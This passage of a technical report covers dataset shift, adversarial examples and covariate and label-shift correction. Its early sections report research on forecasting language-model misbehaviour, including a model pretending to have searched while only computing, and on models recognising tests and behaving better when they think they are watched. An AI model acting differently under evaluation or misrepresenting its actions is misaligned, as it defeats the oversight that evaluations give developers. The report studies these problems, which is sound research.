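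The replays had less of an advantage over a simpler forecast, which assumed that nothing would change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replays were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average score was no better. Where the rates changed most, they were closer in 8 of 11 cases. This matters for safety because developers most need to know about large changes, but the number of cases is small.

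The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the software that generated the replays and the software that served real users. When they removed that source of error, no forecast was wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked therefore caused less error than these software differences.

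The advantage over difficult prompts was not statistically significant in the first GPT-5.4 forecasts, which the team registered before the release (p = 0.13). It became significant when the team improved the procedure after the release but before anyone had looked at the outcomes (p = 0.006). It remained barely significant after the team had seen the results and corrected some errors (p = 0.047). The replays are also likely to miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

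Developers replay conversations before release, but the method is still reactive because it uses requests from the product where the new model will run. A company launching its first product has no such requests. Even at an established company, people may use a more capable model for new purposes, and the researchers caution that their results do not show how well the method would work if model capabilities jumped suddenly.

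Outsiders can try a version of this method without the company's data. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when people were using much older models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, they still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, against 50% for guessing. This version is closer to prevention, and its lower accuracy shows roughly how much recent deployment data improve the forecasts.

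Replays are harder when a model can act as well as talk. A coding assistant may read files, run programs and send network requests, and an unreleased model could do real damage this way on live systems. The researchers therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, when another model tried to pick out the real recording, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator also had a copy of the original files, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

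### Models that recognise a test

A language model's answer can depend on signs that it is being tested, whereas a sepsis model computes its score the same way for study patients and ward patients. Test questions often look like exams or ask for a file with an unlikely name such as "solution.py". If a model behaves better when such signs are present, more tests with the same signs will not show how it behaves with users, just as more X-rays from one hospital do not show how a model will perform at another.

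Language models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to identify which were tests. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large companies did better than its predecessors. Smaller models can also make this distinction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examined six and found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using only the models' internal activity, with an AUC above 0.7 for each model.

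That study, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), measured the models' internal representations, while Li and colleagues measured what models can report when asked. Neither result shows that models think about tests unprompted or act differently when they do.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that researchers at the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open models more often mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test, and that this inflates their safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues which found that such remarks have little effect on what the models do. A correlation between these remarks and safer behaviour can mislead,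 because the most artificial prompts may also contain the most obviously harmful requests, which a model might refuse whether or not it suspected a test.

Experiments that alter a model's internal activity come closer to showing cause and effect. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, describes one by Anthropic on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. However, suppressing such features may also make a model less wary in general, which could itself increase misbehaviour.

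Researchers also disagree about which models are best able to recognise tests. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a finding that this ability grows with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, attributes it mainly to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. The study argues that a safety claim based on a benchmark can mislead unless it specifies which aspect of test awareness the researchers measured. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) likewise distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it.

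Replaying real conversations removes many of the signs that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. In this comparison, though, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas before a release the new model has to continue conversations that an older model began. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript affects how much it seems like a test, even after they regenerated the last nine messages.

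Another approach is to change the model's internal activity during the test. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved as it did with real users. This method is preventive because it needs no deployment data, but it requires access to the model's internals. An evaluator without that access may be unable to determine how the model would behave with real users. The same paper reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

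## Adversarial examples and dataset shift

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. For example, an image classifier may recognise a photograph of a cat but confidently misclassify a copy in which every pixel has changed by an amount too small for a person to see. As with dataset shift, a good score on an ordinary test set does not indicate whether a model will fail in this way.

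### How the two failures differ

Dataset shift is a change in a whole distribution, while an adversarial example is a single input. When a hospital starts to admit older patients, each new X-ray may still resemble one in the training data, with only the mix changed. An adversarial example can fool a model even at the hospital that supplied the training data, when every other patient is typical.

The change in an adversarial example is also small by definition. Researchers set a limit, usually written ε, on how far the altered input can be from the original, and choose it so that the right answer stays the same. Dataset shift has no such limit. A new scanner can change every pixel greatly, and a new definition of sepsis can change the right answer.

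Adversarial examples can be treated as an extreme dataset shift chosen by an attacker. If an attacker altered every input that reached a model, the altered inputs would form a new distribution. The attacker looks for the model's weaknesses, whereas a hospital that causes a shift by replacing its scanners does so for reasons unrelated to them.

Saria and Subbaswamy nevertheless put the two failures in separate categories in their 2019 tutorial. They class adversarial examples as a case of model fragility, which arises when inputs consist of very many numbers, as images do, and predictions are highly sensitive to small changes in them. They call fragility complementary to dataset shift because developers can correct a model for every shift they expect and still end up with a fragile one. They attribute fragility to the model's parameterization, meaning the particular function that training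 arrived at, and therefore describe it as a fitting issue. Their checklist for developers has separate steps for shifts and adversarial examples.

Causal methods for dataset shift don't cover adversarial examples, and a selection diagram shows why. An attacker who alters an X-ray changes the mechanism that produces the image, so the graph needs an arrow from the selection variable S to the image. Conditioning on the image then opens the path S → image ← pneumonia, and the only stable model ignores the image. Ignoring it would be right if the attacker could replace the X-ray with any other picture. But most research on adversarial examples assumes that the attacker must keep the change small, and a selection diagram cannot express that limit.

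### Two models with opposite weaknesses

Two simple models show that neither kind of protection implies the other. Each computes a score by multiplying its inputs by weights and adding the results, and diagnoses a disease if the score is above zero. Half the patients have the disease. Both weight vectors have length 1, so neither model is more sensitive merely because its weights are larger.

The first model gives each of 10,000 inputs a weight of 0.01. Each input is a faint sign of the disease, averaging +0.02 in sick patients and −0.02 in healthy ones, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. These relationships are the same at every hospital. The model's score is the weighted sum of the inputs, so it averages +2 for sick patients and −2 for healthy ones, also with a standard deviation of 1.

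The second model puts a weight of 1 on a single hospital marker, such as a trace the X-ray machine leaves in the image. At the home hospital, staff use one machine for most of the sick patients, so the marker also averages +2 for sick patients and −2 for healthy ones. The next hospital uses one machine for everyone, and the marker averages 0 in both groups there.

Suppose an attacker can change every input by up to 0.01, a hundredth of its normal variation. Moving all 10,000 of the first model's inputs in the harmful direction shifts its score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0. The same limit allows a shift of only 0.01 in the second model's score.

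| Model | Errors at the home hospital | Errors there when an attacker changes every input by 0.01 | Errors at the next hospital, no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 stable inputs | 2.3% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| One hospital marker | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |

If the attacker can change each input by 0.04, the first model gets 97.7% of patients wrong. Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect, because changes in random directions mostly cancel out. For example, random changes of 0.01 typically move the first model's score by about 0.01, a hundredth of what the deliberate change achieves. Ordinary scanner variation is therefore a poor test of resistance to attack.

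Robustness to adversarial examples and robustness to dataset shift are separate properties, but they don't have to conflict. A model would have both if it relied on one strong, stable input, and neither if it relied on thousands of weak, unstable ones.

The result also depends on how the limit measures size:

| Attacker's limit | Largest change in the first model's score | Largest change in the second model's score |
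|---|---|---|
| Each input may change by 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| The whole change may have a length of 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The changes to all inputs may add up to 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The first limit is called ℓ∞, the second ℓ2 and the third ℓ1. Under ℓ1, the marker model is the fragile one, because an attacker can apply all of the allowed change to the marker. A claim that a model resists attack is ambiguous without a stated limit.

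### Training for the worst case

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the training program alters each example to raise the model's loss and then adjusts the model to do better on the altered version. Its aim is to

minimise over f: E_P[ highest ℓ(f(X + δ), Y) for any allowed change δ ]

Distributionally robust optimization, described earlier as a protection against ordinary shift, minimises the highest expected loss over a set of distributions. Adversarial training instead finds the highest loss an attacker could cause by altering each input separately, then minimises the average of these losses.

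*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) connected adversarial examples to dataset shift. It considered all distributions within a distance ρ of the training distribution, where distance is the smallest average movement of cases needed to turn one distribution into the other. If movement is measured as squared distance, moving every patient's input by 0.1 gives an average of 0.01, and so does moving 1% of patients' inputs by 1. A set with ρ = 0.01 therefore includes both a small change to everyone and a large change to a few. It also includes inputs that never occurred in the training data, whereas earlier sets only made existing kinds of patient more common.

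Solving this problem exactly is impractical for a neural network. Sinha and colleagues instead charge the imagined opponent a price k for each unit of cost. For a training example z₀, the opponent's best result is

φ(z₀) = highest value of [ℓ(z) − k · c(z, z₀)] over all altered versions z

where c is the cost of moving from z₀ to z. Training then minimises the average of φ. If the network is smooth and the price is high enough, the expression in brackets has a single peak, so a program can find it reliably. At a low price there may be many peaks, and a program can stop at the wrong one. The same difficulty affects ordinary adversarial training, which may miss the alteration that does the most damage and so comes without a guarantee.

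### What a certificate covers

A certificate of robustness is a proven upper limit on a model's loss under a stated set of changes. Sinha and colleagues derive one from the same quantities. With high probability, for every distance ρ,

worst-case loss ≤ k · ρ + average φ on the training data + allowance for sampling error

Suppose a model's average loss is 0.2, and moving an input can raise the loss by 1 per unit of distance. With a penalty of 5 per unit of squared distance, the opponent's best choice is to move each input by 0.1. This raises the loss by 0.1 and incurs a penalty of 0.05, so the average φ is 0.25. For ρ = 0.01, ignoring sampling error, the certificate is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30. This equals the worst-case average loss, because moving every input by 0.1 raises the loss from 0.2 to 0.3.

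For ρ = 0.25, which allows everyone to move by 0.5, the same calculation gives 1.50, while the true worst case is 0.70. The certificate is still valid but too loose to be informative. In this example, lowering the penalty to 1 would restore the exact answer. In a neural network, a penalty that low may leave many peaks, and then nobody can be sure of having computed φ correctly. The certificates are therefore useful only for small distances.

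Sinha and colleagues claim only small to moderate robustness and warn that the allowance for sampling error may make the limits too large for security-critical uses. In their test on images of handwritten digits, every method they compared was at least 99% accurate on unaltered images. Their method matched or beat the others against imperceptible changes but did worse against large ones. Training with it took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, and the single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training images.

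A limit of 0.30 at ρ = 0.01 does not apply at ρ = 0.02, and Subbaswamy and colleagues count this method among the bounded ones they reject for safety-critical uses. Making ρ very large does not solve the problem, because the distance between images has little to do with their medical meaning. A new scanner might brighten a whole X-ray, changing the image more than erasing the faint shadow of pneumonia would. A set large enough to include the new scanner's images would then also include images with the shadow erased, and no model can diagnose pneumonia from those.

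The set excludes some shifts no matter how large the allowed distance is. In their experiments, Sinha and colleagues gave label changes an infinite transport cost, which makes sense for an attacker who alters an image but not the patient's disease. Every distribution in the set then has the same proportion of sick patients as the training data. Such a certificate for the NIH X-rays could not cover Mount Sinai, where pneumonia was almost thirty times as common.

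Stability has the reverse limitation, because it depends on which mechanisms the developers marked, not on the size of the change. Subbaswamy and Saria described bounded protection against attacks as a problem related to their own, and developers may need both kinds of protection. Saria and Subbaswamy suggest that a model's documentation should list its certificates alongside the shifts its developers considered.

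### Predictive features that break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that the weakness to adversarial examples comes largely from the data, whereas the label "fitting issue" suggests that better training would remove it. On this view, images contain patterns that people can't see but that predict the right label. Ordinary training rewards anything predictive, so models learn these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change to the image.

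Their definitions use a label y, which is either +1 or −1, and a feature f(x), which is any number computed from the input x.

- The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero.
- It is robust if the average is still above zero after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input.

Each input of the first linear model is useful because y · x averages 0.02. It is not robust, because an attacker who can change the input by 0.03 can lower that average to −0.01.

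To test whether such features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took an image of a dog, for example, altered it imperceptibly so that an ordinary model classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They then trained a new model on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. If the alterations were meaningless, the new model should have learned nothing useful.

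| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a new label that depends on the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. The last row is the hardest test because visible features such as ears and fur are consistently paired with the wrong label. Every dog might be labeled "cat", for example. A model that relied on those features would score worse on normal images than it would by guessing.

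In another experiment, the researchers kept only the image features that an adversarially trained model used. A model trained in the ordinary way on the resulting images was considerably resistant to attack. Changing the data had reduced the vulnerability, which is evidence that the fitting procedure is not its only cause. Their theory also explains why an alteration that fools one model often fools another, since both have learned the same fragile features.

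Several researchers replied within months. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that the alterations also carry faint traces of robust features, which could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. This is a stronger objection to the version with random labels than to the other version, where the robust features point the wrong way. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered images that were all mislabelled and found that it, too, worked on normal ones. He concluded that the original result was a special case of learning from another model's errors, which makes it less specific to adversarial examples.

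In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit any useful pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, but claim that useful, fragile features are enough to make a model vulnerable even if it has no other defects.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later objected to calling non-robust features "useful". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they tested robust and non-robust features with ordinary training and with three methods that learn from images without labels. For each method, they divided the accuracy a model reached with one kind of feature by the accuracy reached with the full images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Non-robust features worked well in ordinary training but poorly with the other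 methods, so Li and colleagues regard them as shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This doesn't contradict the accuracy figures in the table, but it counts against the idea that models detect real properties of objects that people miss.

With both adversarial examples and dataset shift, training does not steer a model away from a predictive feature just because the feature is fragile. But a feature can be fragile under attack and not under a change of environment, or the reverse. In the linear examples, the hospital marker is useful and robust by the definitions above, yet it fails at the next hospital, while the 10,000 faint signs stay predictive at every hospital but not under attack. Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness on test images from the same source as the training images, so their experiments do not show which features would stay predictive in a new environment.

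### Whether adversarial training helps under natural shift

If both failures came from the same features, adversarial training should also make models more reliable in new environments. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) tested this on 204 models trained to label photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. Its natural shifts used unmodified images, such as a newly collected test set, photographs of household objects in unusual positions, and video frames.

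They used two measures, because a model that is more accurate on the standard test is usually also more accurate after a shift. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy after the shift minus the accuracy expected of ordinary models with the same standard accuracy. Relative robustness is its accuracy after the shift minus that of the same model without the special training. A method can have high effective robustness but low relative robustness if it lowers accuracy everywhere but lowers it less under shift.

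On ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set, resistance to attack had almost no correlation with effective robustness (−0.05). The results were different for videos, where each model was scored on whichever of several neighbouring frames it handled worst. These frames look nearly the same to a person, so this shift is the most similar to an adversarial change.

| Natural shift | Effective robustness of adversarially trained models | Relative robustness |
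|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
| Neighbouring frames, YTBB-Robust | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |
| Paintings, sculptures and other renditions, ImageNet-R (most robust model only) | +22.7 points | +5.7 points |

On the video tests, adversarial training reduced the accuracy lost to the shift, but it lowered accuracy on unshifted data by more, so an ordinary model would still be the better choice for videos. The exception is ImageNet-R, where one adversarially trained model gained in both respects. That row describes the model with the highest effective robustness, while the video figures are averages, so comparing them overstates how much better adversarial training suits paintings than videos.

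Training on far more data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, but the gains were small and inconsistent. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found a reason why adversarial training can make matters worse. For a linear model with weights w, the attacker can increase the size of any error by

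ε · ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ measures the size of the weights in a way that depends on the attacker's limit. Adversarial training therefore favours weights for which this measure is small, and it can reduce the measure by bringing in extra inputs, including unstable ones.

Adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to dataset shift. Suppose a model has two inputs that both equal the outcome Y in the training data, but only the first has a stable relation to Y. The model can predict Y perfectly by using the first input alone, with weights (1, 0), or by averaging the two, with weights (½, ½), so ordinary training favors neither. An attacker who can change the inputs by at most 0.2 in ℓ2 norm can cause an error of 0.20 in the first case but only 0.14 in the second, so adversarial training favors the average. At a new hospital where the second input equals −Y, the average is 0 for every patient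 and the model is useless.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can cause an error of 0.20 either way, so splitting the weights doesn't help. But if the unstable input is on a larger scale, for example equal to 3Y, a model can rely on it alone with a weight of ⅓, which cuts the possible error to 0.07. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with five inputs. Reliance on unstable inputs grew under ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits, but under ℓ∞ it grew only when those inputs were on a larger scale.

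They then compared 20 adversarially trained image models with ordinary ones. In one test, they placed objects on new backgrounds. An ordinary model lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the backgrounds came from random images instead of images of the same class, while the adversarially trained model with the largest ℓ2 limit lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models lost more than the ordinary ones. In another test, with land birds and water birds on matching or swapped backgrounds, all the ℓ2 models and 60% of the ℓ∞ models had a larger accuracy gap between the two kinds of background than the ordinary models.

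The harm appeared only when a shift broke such associations. The adversarially trained models kept about the same share of their normal accuracy as ordinary models did on images with noise, blur and similar damage, which affects an object and its background equally. They kept a smaller share than ordinary models on photographs of household objects in people's homes. Those photographs also show objects from unusual angles, so the backgrounds may not explain the whole difference.

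Both studies tested image classifiers on non-medical data. For a hospital, the finding about backgrounds matters most, because the background of an X-ray includes metal tokens and machine traces that reveal where the image came from. Adversarial training could make a model depend more on these marks.

### Whether resistance to attack survives a shift

Developers normally measure a model's resistance to attack using data from the training environment, which can be misleading. In the first linear model, for example, suppose another hospital's scanner records every sign more faintly, so that the average score falls from 2 to 1.5 for sick patients and rises from −2 to −1.5 for healthy patients.

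| Environment | Errors on unaltered inputs | Errors when an attacker changes every input by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Home hospital | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Hospital with the fainter scanner | 6.7% | 30.9% |

The shift adds 4.4 points to the ordinary error rate and 15 points to the error rate under attack. The attacker can still move a score by only 1, but many more patients now have scores within 1 of the threshold. A team that checked only ordinary accuracy at the new hospital would miss most of the damage. The problem is harder with neural networks, because their sensitivity to small changes varies from one input to another and may be higher for the kinds of image a new hospital produces.

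Resistance to attack can also come from a feature whose relationship to the label is unstable. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly so that colour predicted the label, and found that models were more accurate under attack when the correlation between colour and label was stronger. They tested the models on images tinted in the same way. Because the added resistance came from the tint, there is no reason to expect it to last where the tint no longer matches the label.

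Measurements of resistance to adversarial examples can be wrong even without dataset shift. Li and colleagues re-examined the finding that ordinary training on robust features produces a robust model. That model showed limited resistance under AutoAttack, a more reliable set of test attacks. Models trained on the same images with other methods showed hardly any resistance.

Developers who need protection against both adversarial examples and dataset shift therefore have to test for them together, by measuring accuracy under attack on data from a second site or on a subsample that imitates the expected shift.

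### When the source of change adapts to the defence

Worst-case methods can guard against situations that no real hospital would produce, such as the earlier example in which doctors test only healthy patients. This objection doesn't hold when someone is trying to cause the worst case.

Worst-case risk is the appropriate measure when a model faces an attacker. Suppose two kinds of change are possible. A specialised model is wrong in 2% of cases under the first kind and 40% under the second, while a balanced model is wrong in 10% under either. If there is no attacker and the second kind occurs 5% of the time, the specialised model's average error is 3.9%, and it is clearly the better choice. An attacker who knows which model is in use will produce the second kind every time, which raises the specialised model's error to 40%, while the balanced model's stays at 10%.

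Waiting for failures is also riskier when there is an attacker. If one input in a million makes a model fail and the model receives 10,000 inputs a day, ordinary use produces a failure about once every 100 days. An attacker who finds such an input can send it as often as they like, or too rarely to trigger an alarm. In the monitoring calculation earlier in this report, detecting a doubling of the error rate required 102 outcomes, but someone who wants a single fraudulent loan adds only one error to the bank's records.

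These points strengthen the argument that developers should act before release, but they weaken its other main premise, that developers can foresee what will change. A hospital's prescribing habits don't depend on which habits a model can withstand, whereas an attacker can study the finished defence and choose an attack its developers left out. The attacker can even use a list of expected attacks to see which ones to avoid. Moayeri and colleagues describe research on attacks and defences as a game of cat and mouse in which the attacker generally has the upper hand.

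A certificate is the main exception, because it covers every change within its limit, including those that nobody has thought of. An attacker therefore has to exceed the limit. That may be easy, because the limits in this research describe invisible changes to an image, and an attacker who does not need to remain unnoticed can make larger ones.

Causal methods can help when developers know which inputs an opponent controls. For example, a lender can expect applicants to learn which answers on a form improve their scores. It can mark stated income as mutable and rely instead on repayment records from other banks, which applicants cannot easily falsify. If the resulting model is stable, it doesn't matter how applicants adapt their answers. However, the lender should not treat every change in applicants' behavior as manipulation, because an applicant who pays off old debts to get a better score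 also becomes a safer borrower.

If opponents get past these defences, the lender has to rely on monitoring and repair. Repairing the model is harder than after an ordinary shift because opponents can study each new version. Retraining on recent applications is also risky because they include any that opponents have submitted.

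## Correcting a model with deployment data

Developers can correct a model for some shifts using only unlabelled inputs from the place of use, provided they know which kind of shift has occurred. With labelled cases, they can test whether they have identified the shift correctly, fine-tune the model or train a new one.

### Reweighting the training cases

Importance weighting corrects for covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but P(Y|X) does not. It counts a training case more heavily if cases like it are more common in deployment. Let p(x) and q(x) be the frequency of input x in training and in deployment, and let L(x) be the model's expected loss on patients with that input. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give the derivation, which multiplies and divides by p(x):

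R_Q(f) = Σₓ q(x) · L(x) = Σₓ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · L(x) = E_P[w(X) · ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The weight is w(x) = q(x)/p(x). L(x) is the same in both environments because P(Y|X) is the same. The last expression is an average over training cases, so developers need deployment inputs to find the weights, but they don't need deployment outcomes.

Suppose 80% of the training patients are young and 20% are old, while 30% of the new hospital's patients are young and 70% are old. The model is wrong for 5% of young patients and 20% of old ones.

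| | Share in training | Share in deployment | Weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 30% | 0.375 | 5% |
| Old | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 20% |

The expected error rate is 8% in the training environment and 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5% at the new hospital. Developers can predict this rise before any patient there has a diagnosis. They can also retrain the model with the weights, so that errors on older patients count for more.

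With many inputs, developers have to estimate the weights. Kellis describes two methods. Developers can estimate p(x) and q(x) separately and divide, or they can mix the two datasets and train a classifier to predict which dataset a case came from. If the datasets are equally large, 70 old patients come from the new hospital for every 20 from the training data, and the odds of 70 to 20 give the weight of 3.5. Both methods require the two datasets to overlap. If the training data contain no patients over 80, there are no cases in that age group to weight.

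Retraining with weights matters most for a model too simple to fit every group. Suppose the risk of a disease is 10% for young patients and 40% for old ones, and a simple model gives everyone the same risk. Its best prediction is 16% for the training mix and 31% for the new one, so the weights nearly double it. A model with a separate prediction for each group learns 10% and 40% with or without weights. Large neural networks are closer to the second case. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that weights influenced an image network mainly early in training. It found no clear benefit under covariate shift, but this is weak evidence because the researchers doubted that their dataset was suitable for the test.

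### The cost of large weights

When a few cases carry most of the weight, chance differences among them have a large effect on the result. A common rule of thumb converts a weighted sample into the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Of 1,000 training cases in the example, 800 have a weight of 0.375 and 200 have a weight of 3.5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,562.5, so the weighted sample is about as informative as 390 unweighted cases (1,000² / 2,562.5).

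Developers can reduce this loss by flattening the weights. *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) describes one way to do this, which is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the weights become 0.61 and 1.87, and the effective sample size rises to about 750. The weighted sample then represents a hospital where 43% of patients are old, rather than 70%, so flattening reduces noise but introduces some bias.

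More inputs make the loss of effective sample size worse. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that, in the limit of large samples, adding an input can never raise the effective sample size. If three independent inputs each shifted as much as age does here, 1,000 cases would have an effective sample size of about 59, and with five such inputs it would be about 9. Lam, Li and Prusty (2019) write in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* that poorly estimated weights increase the noise further.

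As one remedy, Maia Polo and Vicente recommend reducing the number of inputs before weighting. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that weighting a condensed version of the inputs can give a lower expected error than weighting the originals, if the condensed version keeps the information that matters for the outcome and the sample is large enough. But dropping an input that affects the outcome can break the covariate shift assumption, because the relationship between the remaining inputs and the outcome may then differ between the two hospitals.

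### Correcting for a change in how common the disease is

Under label shift the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in the inputs. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to estimate the new prevalence from a classifier's predictions. If sick patients produce the same inputs as before, a fixed classifier flags the same share of them as before. The same is true of healthy patients. For a new prevalence π, the share of patients flagged is therefore

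flagged = sensitivity · π + false-positive rate · (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a classifier had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 on held-out training data, where the prevalence was 10% and the classifier flagged 17% of patients. At the new hospital it flags 24%, so the estimated prevalence there is (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 20%.

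The formula corrects for the classifier's errors, so the classifier need not be accurate or well calibrated. It must, however, flag sick patients at a different rate from healthy ones, and the estimate is unstable if the difference is small. An error of one percentage point in the overall share of patients flagged moves the estimate by 1.4 points when the two rates are 0.8 and 0.1, but by 10 points when they are 0.3 and 0.2.

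With several possible diseases there is one such equation for each prediction the classifier can make. In matrix form, C · w = μ, where C holds the share of training cases with each combination of prediction and true outcome, μ holds the share of deployment cases with each prediction, and w holds the weight for each outcome. The algorithm of Lipton and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Split the training data in half and train a classifier on the first half.
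2. Measure its errors on the second half to obtain C.
3. Run it on the unlabelled deployment data to obtain μ.
4. Solve for the weights, and set any negative weight to zero. If C is too close to having no solution, leave all the weights at 1.
5. Retrain on the first half with those weights.

In the example, sick cases get a weight of 0.20/0.10 = 2 and healthy cases get a weight of 0.80/0.90 = 0.89. If the model outputs well-calibrated probabilities, developers can skip the retraining and multiply the odds of disease by 2/0.89, or 2.25. A predicted risk of 30% then becomes 49%.

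In experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, the correction improved accuracy and could handle datasets too large for the rival method. The researchers created the shifts by changing only how often each class appeared, so the label shift assumption was guaranteed to hold. They warn that applying the correction when nothing has shifted may make the classifier worse.

### Two explanations for the same number of alarms

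The estimate of 20% is right only if the classifier's error rates have not changed. Suppose the prevalence is still 10%, but different equipment at the new hospital raises the false-positive rate to 17.8%. The classifier then flags 0.8 × 10% + 0.178 × 90% ≈ 24% of patients, the same share as before.

| | Training hospital | New hospital, more disease | New hospital, different equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
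| Prevalence | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 17.8% |
| Patients flagged | 17% | 24% | 24% |
| Flagged patients who have the disease | 47% | 67% | 33% |

If equipment is the cause, the label-shift correction makes the model worse because it raises every predicted risk, even though doctors should trust an alarm less than they did at the training hospital. Butler and colleagues use the term "anti-causal features shift" for this kind of change, in which the outcome is as common as before but shows up differently in the inputs.

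Lipton and colleagues suggest a partial check, in which developers apply the estimated weights to the training cases and compare the resulting mix of inputs with the inputs from the new hospital. A clear mismatch counts against label shift, but a match doesn't prove it. If the new equipment makes one healthy patient in nine look exactly like a sick one, the false-positive rate is 17.8% and the inputs have the same distribution as they would with a prevalence of 20%. No amount of unlabelled data can then distinguish the two explanations.

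Diagnosing a few flagged patients can help developers tell whether disease has become more common or the hospital's equipment has changed. If doctors investigate 21 flagged patients and the developers conclude that disease has increased when most of them turn out to be sick, the developers will be wrong about 6% of the time, provided these are the only two possibilities. Knowing that the hospital has just bought new machines may settle the question without any test.

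### Adapting while the model runs

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model using the unlabelled cases it receives after deployment. Many methods change batch normalisation, a step in some neural networks that rescales each internal value using its average and standard deviation. The simplest method replaces the average and standard deviation from training with those of the current batch. For example, if a value had an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, but a batch of images from a new scanner gives 14 and 4, a reading of 18 is treated as one standard deviation above average instead of four.

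A widely used method called TENT also adjusts the network's scaling settings to make its predictions more confident. It does this by minimising their entropy, −Σ p · log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each possible answer. But confident predictions can still be wrong. A model that gave every patient a 100% probability of being healthy would have an entropy of zero, even if some of them were ill.

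Rescaling has the same weakness as the label-shift formula. If the average rose because the batch has more pneumonia patients, using the new average removes part of the real signal. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) notes that researchers often get good results in mild tests, where each batch contains one type of shift and a shuffled mix of outcomes. Small batches, several shifts at once and a changing balance of outcomes are harder to handle, and all three are likely in a hospital.

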